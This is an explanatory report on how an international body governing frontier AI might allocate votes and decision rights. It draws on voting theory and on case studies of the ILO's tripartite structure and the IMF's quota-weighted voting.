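# Who Should Vote in an International Body Governing Advanced AI

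## What decision rights are and how voting rules differ

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of firms, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. (Stanford HAI's web summary gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China.) Companies built 87 of the 95 models in the chapter's count, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. Computing power is at least as concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

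Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that people can use AI products across borders and that accidents and misuse cross borders too, so a state may be unable to manage the risks even at home through its own laws. Yet the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed, Vashistha (2026) writes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that within the United States, too, a handful of executives and officials make the decisions without answering to voters.

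An international body with authority over frontier AI might set safety standards, check that developers follow them, or control inputs such as chips. Its founders would have to settle who makes these decisions, and international organisations have done this in many ways.

### The powers within a decision

Decision rights are the formal powers to propose, vote on, block, carry out and review a body's decisions. A member that can vote but has none of the other powers may have little influence. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) distinguished between initiating, ratifying, implementing and monitoring a decision. They argued that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk survive partly because some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and check them.

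The number of votes a measure needs can depend on who proposes it. In the Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on EU law, a measure generally needs 55% of members if the European Commission proposed it and 72% otherwise. A single member's power to block a decision can depend on what happens by default. The World Trade Organization (WTO) normally works by consensus, so a decision passes without a vote unless a member formally objects. In trade disputes, however, a panel's ruling takes effect unless all members agree to reject it, so one member cannot block it alone.

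For AI, the rights to carry out and review decisions may be the hardest to give to anyone outside the firms. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that frontier labs have most of the ability to develop new models and most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses. Governments could hold every vote and still depend on those labs to carry out decisions and report the results honestly.

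### The choices in a voting rule

Most of the charter examples here come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author describes as a rough research note that took about twenty hours. It is more useful for learning what the rules are than for judging how well they work.

The first choice is whom to admit as members. A body can admit all states or only a few, and it can also admit firms, experts and civil society. A multistakeholder body gives these non-state groups formal decision rights. A tripartite body gives votes to governments, employers and workers.

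Early international organisations gave each state one vote and required unanimity, because diplomats thought imposing a decision on an unwilling state violated its sovereignty. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries moved to majority voting because unanimity was impractical for them, their powers were narrow, and their delegates were often technical experts, who accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats.

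Other bodies weight votes by money, trade or population. A member's vote weight, its share of all votes, can differ greatly from its voting power, which is how often its vote changes the result. ITER, the international fusion project, gives Europe 45.6% of the votes and six other members 9.1% each, a fivefold difference. If ITER decided everything by a simple majority of those votes (many of its decisions actually need unanimity), Europe would need only one partner to win, while the other six would all have to vote together to win without it. Europe's vote would change the result in 62 of the 64 ways the other members could vote, and each smaller member's vote would do so in 2 of 64, giving Europe 31 times the voting power of any other member.

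The threshold is the share of votes that a decision needs. It can give a member a veto, the power to block a decision alone, even if no rule grants one. For example, if a measure needs 85% of the votes, any member with more than 15% can block it. Other vetoes are granted to members by name, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council.

Written voting thresholds can mislead about how an organisation decides. Almost all international organisations have official voting rules, but many often decide by consensus (Lockwood Payton 2010). Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 organisations and found an abrupt and widespread rise in consensus decision-making. Voting rules may still affect consensus decisions, since members bargain differently when they know who would win a vote.

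When a large membership leaves decisions to a small board, the allocation of seats matters as much as the allocation of votes. Some boards reserve seats for particular members. Others use constituencies, which are groups of members that share one seat or choose one representative. At the World Bank, a director cannot split the votes of the countries that elected him or her, so a country that disagrees with its group has its votes cast for the side it opposes.

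Chambered voting sorts members into groups and requires a decision to satisfy each group separately. Compte and Jehiel (2024) describe a version in which a proposal passes unless a majority within any one group vetoes it. Commodity agreements modelled on the International Wheat Agreement gave exporting and importing countries equal total votes and weighted the votes within each group. The "binding triad", described in the Foreign Service Journal (2006), would let the UN General Assembly make binding law through measures supported by most states, by states with most of the world's people, and by states paying most of the budget.

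### Decision costs and exploitation costs

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes 2014) judges all the major voting systems unsatisfactory. It blames great-power politics less than the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects each member. Such a rule must limit both decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, plus the loss when good agreements are never reached. Exploitation costs are the harm a member suffers when others outvote it.

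The idea goes back to *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Suppose that k members out of N must agree. For any one member, the expected harm from other people's choices, C(k), falls as k rises and reaches zero at k = N, because nobody consents to their own injury. The time and effort needed to reach a decision, D(k), rise with k, steeply so near N, where no member's consent can be replaced and members can gain by holding out. The best rule for that member is the k that minimizes C(k) + D(k). Dougherty notes in a later study of the model that unanimity would be best if reaching decisions took no time or effort. Buchanan and Tullock also concluded that the threshold should depend on the type of decision. People will want something close to unanimity for decisions that could badly harm them and will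 accept a lower threshold for ordinary public business.

*Lit review of some international organisations*, the forum version of the Forethought note, quotes Posner and Sykes applying this to states. Unanimity ensures that no state ends up worse off, but it blocks measures that would do more good than harm unless the winners compensate the losers. If a measure would benefit four states by 3 each and harm a fifth by 1, the group would gain 11, but the fifth state can block it. Even a state that stands to gain can hold out for a payment. Majority rule removes both problems, but it can pass measures that do more harm than good. If a measure would benefit three of five states by 1 each and harm the other two by 3 each, it passes by three votes to two even though the group loses 3 overall.

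To see how quickly the balance shifts, suppose each of five members favours a measure with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three favour it is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 31%. For exactly four it is 36%, and for all five 17%. Adding the cases that meet each voting threshold gives the chance that the measure passes, shown in the middle column below. The last column gives the chance that it passes when one particular member opposes it, a rough measure of that member's risk of being outvoted.

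| Votes needed out of five | Measure passes | Passes over one member's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 84% | 65% |
| Four | 53% | 24% |
| Five | 17% | 0% |
| Three, including one veto holder | 64% | 55% for an ordinary member, 0% for the veto holder |

Raising the requirement from three votes to four cuts the objector's exposure by 41 percentage points and the chance of a decision by 31. Raising it from four to five reduces exposure by less, 24 points, and the chance of a decision by more, 36 points. Giving one member a veto protects that member completely but barely protects the others. Dividing members into chambers also makes decisions less likely. If fifteen such members vote together by simple majority, the measure passes 95% of the time; if they split into three chambers of five and each chamber must approve, it passes 59% of the time.

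Real members do not vote independently, because allies vote together. If all five always voted alike, the measure would pass 70% of the time under every threshold. Posner and Sykes therefore expect groups of similar members to adopt weaker voting rules. The arithmetic also holds the measure fixed, but a proposer who needs a fourth vote will usually amend the text to get it.

Members also have protections outside the voting rule. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weak states accept the risk of being outvoted when they have a right to leave. Among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, they found exit clauses more often where majorities or weighted votes decide. But strong states can also leave to get around members who refuse to agree. When some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, resisted new commitments, the major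 trading powers withdrew and founded the WTO by a new treaty. Any country that wanted to keep its trade benefits with them had to join and accept the new terms, so the power to refuse gave the holdouts little protection.

Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting as a remedy. A member can buy extra votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, so votes reflect how strongly members care. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too new and unusual for any organisation to adopt soon.

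### Who has a claim to a vote

A voting rule also needs a reason for including some parties and not others. The most familiar reason is that people should have a say in what affects them. On this view, larger countries deserve more votes because, as *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) observes, more of their people live with the consequences. Posner (2006), in *International Law*, similarly argues that one vote per state is inconsistent with democracy because some states are huge and others tiny. But AI affects nearly everyone, so the principle excludes almost no one. It also leaves open who should speak for the people affected, since even a government with a billion citizens may represent them badly.

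Being bound by a rule is a narrower ground for having a vote. A state that must obey a rule can reasonably ask to consent to it, and a developer facing a ban on a training run could ask the same. But if every bound party must consent, decisions require unanimity, and the party whose conduct the others most want to restrain can veto the rule.

Funders say that those who pay should control how the money is spent. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, which tied part of the American contribution to the United Nations to weighted voting on its budget. Tying votes to money shuts out those who cannot pay, and it can let members keep their votes after they start paying less. Forethought quotes a criticism that the World Bank's ownership shares reflected contributions at its founding, but that some major shareholders, especially the United States, now have influence out of proportion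 to what they pay.

Experts can argue that a body without them will make mistakes, and Segal's point about where knowledge of the models is held strengthens that argument. But it is a better reason to consult experts than to give them a vote. Knowing how likely a model is to cause harm does not determine how much risk other people should bear, and many of the people who know most work for the firms the body would govern.

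The claim from control is the least principled and may be the hardest to ignore. *Reconciling Power and Equality* warns that powerful states may participate less, or work behind the scenes to undo decisions, if their votes fall too far below their actual power. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* reaches a similar result formally. Weights proportional to each group's stake are efficient, but when cooperation is voluntary, the groups with the least reason to cooperate need extra weight, and where nobody can enforce the decisions, some may need a veto. Such a rule rewards threats to leave. It also becomes outdated when power shifts. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes bodies whose post-1945 bargains now need reform for this reason.

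### Legitimacy, capture and decisiveness

Comparing bodies as different as a lending fund and a nuclear inspectorate takes common tests, and evidence that an outsider can observe.

A body has legitimacy when those affected accept its right to decide, because of how it decides or what it achieves. Members show this acceptance by joining, paying and complying with decisions that go against them. They show that they don't accept it by quitting, withholding money or founding a rival. For example, in 1964 developing countries set up the UN Conference on Trade and Development as an alternative to GATT. Surveys are also evidence of legitimacy, though a survey of delegates measures the opinion of insiders. Compliance is weaker evidence when members had no real alternative, as in the move from GATT to the WTO.

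Capture is a lasting tilt of a body's decisions towards a narrow interest and away from its stated purpose. Proving it requires a years-long pattern of decisions that favour one group at the expense of that purpose, and preferably a visible route of influence, such as control of seats, staff, funding or information. The Loop mentions privileged access to an organisation's bureaucracy as one informal channel, but access alone does not prove capture. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025, but these figures do not show what legislators did after hearing them. A large member winning under a weighted voting rule is not capture either, unless the results depart from the body's purpose.

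Decisiveness is the ability to reach a decision and put it into effect in the time the problem allows. The evidence for it is how long a body takes to move from proposal to decision and from decision to action, and which measures its members blocked or diluted. A unanimous vote for a text without substance counts against the body. The time allowed depends on the subject, and for AI it is short. By Stanford HAI's figures, global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace holds and a body takes two years to agree on a limit, there will be roughly eleven times as much computing capacity when the limit is applied as when the talks began.

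## The International Labour Organization: votes for governments, employers and workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, is the UN agency that sets international labour standards. The governments of its 187 member states hold half of the votes at its annual conference, and employers and workers hold the other half. Louis (2019), in *Who Decides?*, describes this tripartite structure as unique among international organisations. Employers have voted for more than a century on rules they may later have to follow, and AI developers with votes in an international body would be in a similar position.

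Most ILO standards are conventions or recommendations. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, and a recommendation is non-binding guidance.

### Delegations and the Governing Body

The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) gives each state four delegates to the International Labour Conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. They vote individually, so a workers' delegate can oppose their own government. Delegates may bring advisers, who can vote only when standing in for them. A state normally loses its votes once it owes two full years of contributions.

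The Conference adopts conventions, but a smaller Governing Body sets its agenda. The Governing Body also elects the Director-General, prepares the budget and can open an inquiry into a state's conduct. It has 56 voting members, of whom 28 represent governments, 14 employers and 14 workers. The employers' and workers' delegates to the Conference each elect their own 14 members. The Governing Body also has 66 deputy members, who have no vote.

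Ten of the 28 government seats belong to states "of chief industrial importance". *What is the ILO Governing Body?*, a guide from the International Organisation of Employers, calls these seats permanent. Five are held by European states (France, Germany, Italy, Russia and the United Kingdom), three by Asian states (China, India and Japan), and the other two by Brazil and the United States. The other governments elect the remaining 18. The permanent seats do not closely match financial contributions. Canada, Mexico and Spain long paid more than Brazil, Russia or India, according to Louis. The Governing Body decides which states qualify, and it last changed the list in 1983. No African state is on the list, and the African group wants the ILO either to abolish the reserved seats or to give some to African states.

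In 1986 the Conference adopted an amendment that would abolish the reserved seats. Under Article 36 of the Constitution, it takes effect only when two-thirds of all members have ratified it, including at least five of the ten states with reserved seats. Any six of those ten can therefore block the amendment by not ratifying it, and few of the ten have ratified. The Governing Body was still receiving updates on ratification in spring 2026, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026). The Governing Body also agreed to reconsider which states should hold the seats and scheduled the decision for November 2026.

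### The two-thirds rule

If every member sent a full delegation and every delegate voted, governments would cast 374 votes, employers 187 and workers 187, for a total of 748. A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, which would be 499.

| Delegates voting together | Their votes | Further votes needed to pass a convention |
|---|---|---|
| All governments | 374 | 125 |
| All governments and all workers | 561 | 0 |
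| All employers and all workers | 374 | 125 |
| All workers | 187 | 312 |

Even if they all agree, governments cannot pass a convention alone, but they can pass one with the support of either the employers or the workers. If all workers favour a convention and all employers oppose it, it needs 312 of the 374 government votes (83%) to pass.

Blocking a convention takes 250 votes. The employers have 187, so they need another 63 from governments, or 16.8% of the government votes. Thirty-two governments could supply them. More generally, employers hold a quarter of all votes and governments hold half, so if all the employers vote against a convention, they need just over one-sixth of the government delegates to join them to exceed one-third of the total. The same applies to workers.

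Employers and workers therefore each need allies to block a convention. If the ILO used chambered voting, in which each group must separately approve a convention by simple majority, 94 employers could block one without any government's help. Most other Conference decisions need only a simple majority, but governments voting together would still fall one vote short if everyone else opposed them.

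Besides the high threshold, ILO governments are protected by the rule that a convention binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that loses the vote can carry on as before. Employers and workers have less protection, since their government may ratify a convention that they voted against. If a convention falls short of a two-thirds majority at the Conference, the states that want it can still conclude it among themselves.

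### The right-to-strike dispute

Convention 87, adopted in 1948, protects the freedom of workers and employers to organise. It does not mention strikes, but the ILO's supervisory bodies came to interpret it as protecting a right to strike. The International Court of Justice recounts the history in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). In 1952 the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights, but did not tie it to Convention 87. By 1992 the Committee of Experts, a panel of independent specialists who examine states' reports, had concluded that the convention covered strikes. Employers' representatives had been objecting since 1989.

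The dispute stopped part of the ILO's work in 2012. Each year a tripartite committee of the Conference selects some of the cases the experts have raised and discusses them with the governments concerned. That year the employers' and workers' groups could not agree on a list. The employers considered the experts' comments on strikes illegitimate and were unwilling to discuss cases that concerned Convention 87 or referred to a right to strike. The committee therefore discussed no cases of non-compliance, including those unrelated to strikes.

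The Constitution gives employers no veto over supervision, but they had one in practice because the committee could not start without a list that both groups accepted. Because of the episode, the committee has avoided the right to strike in its conclusions on Convention 87 since 2012.

In 2013 the employers asked the Committee of Experts to state in its reports that its views were not legally binding. They argued that the Constitution gave the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, the authority to interpret conventions. Ten years later the workers asked for a referral to that court, and the employers opposed it.

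The ILO's *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023) records that the chair of the workers' group made the request in July 2023 and that 36 governments supported it. The draft resolution asked first whether Convention 87 protects the right to strike, and second whether the Committee of Experts had the authority to decide this and to specify the right's limits. The final version left out the second question, although the experts' authority had been central to the employers' complaint.

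The Governing Body voted on 10 November 2023. The International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion* gives the result as 33 to 21, with 2 abstentions. According to The Geneva Observer's *Seized by the ILO, the International Court of Justice Will Rule*, seven governments sided with the employers: China, Russia, Eswatini, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Uganda. Together with the 14 employers, they account for all 21 votes against. If the 14 workers all voted in favour, so did 19 governments. The result would have been a tie if six of those governments had voted against.

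IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* gives the losing side's argument that the three groups should have negotiated the scope of the right to strike. The next day, the Governing Body considered adding a new standard on strikes to the 2024 Conference agenda, which could have started such a negotiation. The Nigerian Tribune's *ILO refers dispute on right to strike to International Court of Justice* reports that the Governing Body did not endorse the proposal.

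The Court took thirty months to give its opinion. It invited written submissions from states and from six organisations with consultative status at the ILO, including the main international federations of employers and unions. On 21 May 2026 it advised, by ten votes to four, that Convention 87 protects the right to strike.

The convention allows workers' organisations to organise their "activities", and the Court reasoned that strikes fall within the ordinary meaning of that word. It applied the usual rules for interpreting treaties, rejecting some participants' argument that the drafting records of an ILO convention deserve special weight because they reflect deliberations among governments, employers and workers. It gave "great weight" to the supervisory bodies' views, but only as supplementary evidence. Employers therefore had a vote in writing the convention but no special say in how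 it was later interpreted.

The opinion leaves much of the practical dispute open because the Court did not determine the right's content, its scope or the conditions for exercising it, which the employers wanted to negotiate. The Court also declined to consider the experts' competence, since the Governing Body had dropped that question. The opinion is not legally binding (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *International Court of Justice advisory opinion recognizes the right to strike*, 2026), and the Governing Body was due to consider its response in November 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion.

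The opinion came fourteen years after the 2012 breakdown. Failed attempts to negotiate an agreement took up most of that time. The voting rule explains little of the delay, because the Constitution allowed a referral throughout and the Governing Body took only four months to approve one after the workers' group asked.

The employers stayed in the ILO after losing the vote. On 16 November 2026 the Governing Body re-elected the Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, by secret ballot. He received 51 votes, with 5 abstentions and none against, as 王 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency in *国际劳工组织总干事洪博获连任*. Even if all five abstentions came from employers, nine of the 14 voted for him.

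### Convention 193 on platform work

The ILO moved faster on Convention 193, which covers work that people get through digital platforms, such as taxi driving, food delivery and data labelling. The Governing Body put the subject on the agenda in 2023, and the three groups negotiated the text at the Conferences of 2025 and 2026. A committee approved it on 11 June 2026, and the full Conference adopted it the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. (Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* gives 38 abstentions.)

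About three years from agenda to adoption is quick for a treaty open to 187 states but slow compared with AI development. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase about 36-fold in that time.

The convention deals directly with one use of AI. Many platforms use software to allocate tasks, set pay, rate workers or suspend their accounts, a practice called algorithmic management. Companies must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor or evaluate them and how these systems affect their working conditions. A worker who loses pay or access to an account because of an automated decision can ask for a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement".

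The employers could not have stopped the convention alone, but the vote suggests that they did not try very hard at the end. Up to 187 employers' delegates could have voted, yet only 44 delegates voted against or abstained, including some from governments. Many employers' delegates must therefore have supported the text or stayed away.

Human Rights Watch reports that employers and a few governments argued for more flexible and less prescriptive rules during the negotiations. Workers and most governments wanted stronger protections. The final text suggests that employers gave ground by accepting a binding treaty that covers informal and self-employed workers as well as employees. The treaty protects all of them against forced labour and discrimination, and gives them the right to organise and bargain collectively. Workers appear to have accepted that other protections depend on employment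 status. The treaty guarantees employees at least the applicable minimum wage, but governments need only consider whether to extend minimum wages to other platform workers. Platform workers' social security must be no worse than that of other workers with the same status, which may not be much for the self-employed.

The three groups also ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance, so governments have a binding text with several broad phrases and little agreed advice on how to apply them.

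The vote alone does not bind any state to the convention. Each government must submit it to its legislature or other competent authority, normally within a year, but need not ratify it. ILO conventions usually come into force a year after two states have ratified, and then only for those states. The United States, where several of the largest platforms are headquartered, voted against, as did New Zealand. The United Kingdom, Argentina and Bangladesh were among those that abstained. The 98% majority among those voting yes or no is therefore a poor predictor of how many platform workers will gain protection.

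### Who speaks for workers and employers

Governments nominate all four members of their delegations. They must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, if any exist. They do not always need the agreement of the largest organisation. In 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, upheld the Dutch government's choice of a workers' delegate whom several smaller union federations supported and the largest opposed.

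Anyone who doubts a delegate's credentials can challenge them, and the Conference can refuse to admit the delegate by a two-thirds vote. If it rejects a workers' delegate because the government chose the wrong person, the employers' delegate from the same country can still speak but loses the right to vote. This keeps the number of employers' and workers' votes equal, but the government keeps both of its votes even though it caused the problem.

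The rules work least well where the state controls the unions or owns the firms. A delegate from such a country may pass the formal test because no independent organisation exists, and the government then has three or four votes in practice. This problem contributed to the US withdrawal from the ILO in 1977. In its 1975 notice of withdrawal, the US government had complained that workers' and employers' delegates were losing their independence. The United States rejoined in 1980.

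The employers' and workers' groups have used their own elections to limit such delegates' influence. When the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, Louis writes, the other members made every effort to keep Soviet employers and workers off the Governing Body. No Russian employer won a deputy seat until the late 1990s, and China had no workers' or employers' representative there until around 2000. In the 2017 elections, a Chinese workers' representative became a full member, but the Russian workers' representative and the employers from both countries remained deputies without a vote.

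These elections protect the groups' independence, but they also concentrate power. Louis describes most elections to the Governing Body as a formality, because the International Trade Union Confederation has already chosen the workers and the IOE has chosen the employers. Christian unions, a minority in the world's union movement, asked for proportional elections and never got them. Members often stay for decades, and one Mexican union representative served from 1954 to 1999. Long service can also help people from small countries. Roy Trotman of Barbados led the workers' group from 2002 to 2011, a position his country's size or wealth would not have earned him.

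A seat on the Governing Body also does not protect its holder at home. Aliaksandr Yarashuk, who leads Belarus's independent union federation, was a member when the Belarusian authorities imprisoned him. The Governing Body noted his release in November 2025. By the following spring, according to the ILO chairperson's report, Belarus had still not returned his passport or resumed paying his pension.

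Most of the world's workers have no union, and by the ILO's estimates well over half work informally, without the legal or social protection that normally comes with a job. A union can be the most representative organisation in its country and still have few informal workers as members. Other groups have tried to speak for these workers. Cooperatives complained in 1919 that the tripartite system excluded them, and later proposals for "tripartism plus" would have given civil society a larger role. Unions and employers have generally opposed such proposals, arguing that non-governmental organisations are not representative. Louis adds that they fear weakening collective bargaining and giving official recognition to forms of work that harm workers.

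Domestic workers got closer to the negotiations than most outsiders. When the Conference adopted a convention on domestic work in 2011, about a dozen delegations included representatives of specialist associations, some of them unions. Louis found that these representatives raised awareness among the delegates but did not radically change the balance of power. Convention 193 is another case in which the established groups produced rules for people they mostly do not represent. Both conventions show that unions can act for outsiders, but outsiders have no vote of their own to use if unions choose not to act for them.

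Small firms have a similar problem, because each country's single employers' delegate represents multinationals and family shops alike. Their interests may differ. A strict rule on platform work, for example, could burden a delivery company but help the small taxi firm that competes with it. The employers' group has no separate seats for small businesses, and a national federation has a reason to listen to the large members that pay most of its dues.

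Money is another possible route to influence. By Louis's figures, the ILO expected about $486 million in voluntary funding for 2018–19, compared with a regular budget of $626 million. Some voluntary funding came from the tobacco industry, which paid for projects against child labour on tobacco farms. In 2017 health groups urged the ILO to stop accepting the industry's money, arguing that the partnerships improved its reputation. Employers and several tobacco-growing countries defended the projects. The Governing Body postponed a decision more than once, and the agreements ran out in 2018.

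The employers had a donor to defend and votes to defend it with, so the dispute is a fair warning about letting an industry fund a body in which it votes. It is weaker evidence that the industry captured the ILO, because the projects addressed a real labour problem and the delay did not permanently bias the ILO's standards.

The clearest lasting imbalance is among governments, where rich states keep an advantage even though employers and workers also vote. A group of about thirty industrialised market economies, including the main contributors to the budget, has no formal status in the Constitution, but Louis concludes that it exercises most of the governments' decision-making power. Officials from Canada and Britain told her that other members pay attention when the group speaks, and that it matters more to them than their regional groups do.

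### Votes and compliance

Defenders of tripartism usually argue that people comply more readily with rules they helped to write. Employers know which requirements are workable, and an employers' federation that has voted for a convention may find it harder to oppose the same rules at home. Proposals to copy tripartism for AI rely on a similar argument about developers.

The ILO's experience gives this some support, mostly because employers and workers also help monitor compliance with the rules. Unions and employers' associations can send the Committee of Experts their own information about a state's conduct. They can also allege that a government has broken a convention it ratified, and a Conference delegate can file a complaint that can lead to a commission of inquiry. Workers' delegates filed such a complaint against Bangladesh in 2019. According to the ILO report, talks between the country's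 government, employers and unions had led by spring 2026 to an ordinance amending the labour law, but the Governing Body kept the complaint open.

Employers' delegates brought a similar complaint against Venezuela in 2015, with less success. In November 2025 the Governing Body deplored the lack of progress on the recommendations of the resulting inquiry. Belarus has resisted for longer. In 2004 an inquiry reported on its treatment of unions, and in 2023 the Conference took the rare step of calling on members to act against it. In spring 2026 the Governing Body was still asking Belarus to admit a tripartite mission.

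These cases support a right to complain more clearly than a right to vote, since an organisation could file complaints without voting on conventions. They also mostly test whether governments comply, rather than whether firms do. The 2012 breakdown counts against the defence, because the employers used their place in the supervisory system to stop it from examining anyone.

An employers' delegate can also vote for a convention that the delegate's own government never ratifies. The United States and Brazil, which both have reserved seats on the Governing Body, have not ratified Convention 87 almost eighty years after its adoption.

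## The International Monetary Fund: votes weighted by quota

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), founded in 1944, lends to countries in financial trouble and advises its 191 member states on economic policy. Each member has a quota, a sum it must be ready to contribute, and a larger quota brings more votes. Members' voting shares are meant to change as their economies grow and shrink, whereas the ILO's constitution fixes the shares of governments, employers and workers. Every few years, therefore, some IMF members have to agree to lose votes.

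### From quota to votes

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) lists four uses of a quota. It sets the most a member must contribute, provides most of the member's votes, limits how much the member can normally borrow, and determines the member's share when the IMF issues special drawing rights (SDRs). An SDR is a reserve asset that the IMF also uses as its unit of account. Its value is based on a basket of five currencies.

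A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus about 1,450 basic votes, which are the same for everyone. The United States has the largest quota, about SDR 82.99 billion, and all quotas together come to about SDR 477 billion. Its share of the votes therefore works out as follows:

- US votes: 829,900 from its quota + 1,450 basic votes ≈ 831,400
- All votes: 4.77 million from quotas + (191 × 1,450) basic votes ≈ 5.05 million
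- US share: 831,400 ÷ 5.05 million ≈ 16.5%

The IMF's table for 2024 lists the United States with 831,401 votes, or 16.50% of the total. Basic votes make almost no difference to the United States, but they account for nearly all of Nauru's 1,480 votes.

Basic votes once made up a larger share of the total, but they did not keep up as quotas grew. *The Governance* (2024), a paper published by the G24 group of developing countries, attributes the imbalance in voting power between industrial and developing countries partly to this decline. In 2008 the governors passed a reform that stopped the decline by fixing basic votes at a constant share of the total, now a little over 5%. According to Petróczy's review of earlier research, Dennis Leech and Robert Leech calculated that returning basic votes to their 1946 level would help poorer countries but leave the United States with outsized power.

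Members also agreed on the current quota formula in 2008:

Calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is a member's percentage of the world total. Forethought gives the definitions:

- GDP is a blend of two measures, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries.
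- Openness is the sum of a country's yearly payments and receipts for goods, services, income and transfers.
- Variability is the standard deviation of its receipts and net capital flows.
- Reserves are its average holdings of foreign currency and gold over twelve months.

The exponent of 0.95 slightly narrows the differences between countries. If one country's weighted total is ten times another's, its calculated share is about 8.9 times as large.

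The same formula has to serve all four uses of a quota, which call for different measures. Variability, for example, suggests that a country may need to borrow. That is a reason to let it borrow more, but not an obvious reason to give it more votes. A body that weighted votes by computing capacity would avoid mixing borrowing needs with voting power, but it would have to measure something that changes much faster than GDP.

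The IMF uses the formula only as a guide when it raises quotas, and actual shares can stay far from the calculated ones for years. Japan has 6.14% of the votes and China 6.08%, although China's economy is more than four times as large at market exchange rates. Politics may also affect the shares. Petróczy cites Clark's study of the IMF and World Bank from 1951 to 2010, which found that military alliances and social networks influenced voting weights beyond what economic indicators explained.

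### Two boards and three thresholds

The Board of Governors is the IMF's highest body. Each member appoints one governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. The governors normally meet once a year, and they may delegate all but a few reserved powers to the Executive Board.

The Executive Board runs the IMF from day to day. According to the IMF, its 25 directors usually meet several times a week and rely largely on papers that management and staff prepare. The largest members each have their own director. The others form constituencies, and each constituency's director casts all its votes as a block. The Bretton Woods Project (2020), which campaigns for reform of the IMF and World Bank, counted eight members with a director to themselves, while 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa shared two. The region has since gained a third director.

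Constituencies can increase the power of their largest members. Suppose one country with 1.8% of the votes forms a group with ten others that have 0.1% each. The larger country can choose the director without the others' support, and that director then casts all 2.8%. Leech and Leech criticised the system for giving Belgium and the Netherlands too much influence in this way.

The directors try to reach consensus and rarely take formal votes. When they do vote, the threshold depends on the subject. The blocking groups below are based on the vote shares in Petróczy's study.

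| Votes needed | Main uses | Members that could block together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Most decisions, including ordinary loans | Any group with half the votes (the G7 countries have 41.2%) |
| 70% | Some financial decisions, such as those on investments | The United States, Japan, Germany and France (32.0%) |
| 85% | Changes to quotas and amendments to the founding treaty | The United States alone (16.5%) |

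The United States can veto these decisions because they need 85% of the votes and the other 190 members together hold only 83.5%, though no article of the treaty explicitly gives it a veto. No other country can block them alone, but several groups could. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium together have 15.4% of the votes. Six members of the BRICS group of emerging economies (China, India, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Iran) have 15.2%.

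The US veto is also hard to remove. The United States would lose it if its voting share fell by about 1.5 percentage points, but a quota change that large would need 85% of the votes, and therefore American consent.

Amendments to the treaty need the approval of three-fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes, according to a 2008 IMF brief. This gives small states some protection, because seventy-seven of the smallest members could together block an amendment with only about a twentieth of the votes. The rule does not protect them in decisions on quotas or loans.

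### How the threshold changes voting power

The Banzhaf index measures voting power by counting how often each member's vote is decisive. Suppose that three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. Three combinations can win:

| Members in favour | Votes | Members whose withdrawal would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the member with 50 |

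That makes five decisive votes. The member with 50 votes casts three of them, so its power is 60%. The other two cast one each, so the member with 49 votes has the same power, 20%, as the member with a single vote. If the threshold were 100, all three would have equal power.

Petróczy applied the index to the Board of Governors. Its 191 members can form about 3 × 10⁵⁷ combinations, too many to check one by one, so the calculation used software that stores the combinations in compressed form. Petróczy computed each member's power at every threshold from 50% to 87% and compared it with the member's share of the votes.

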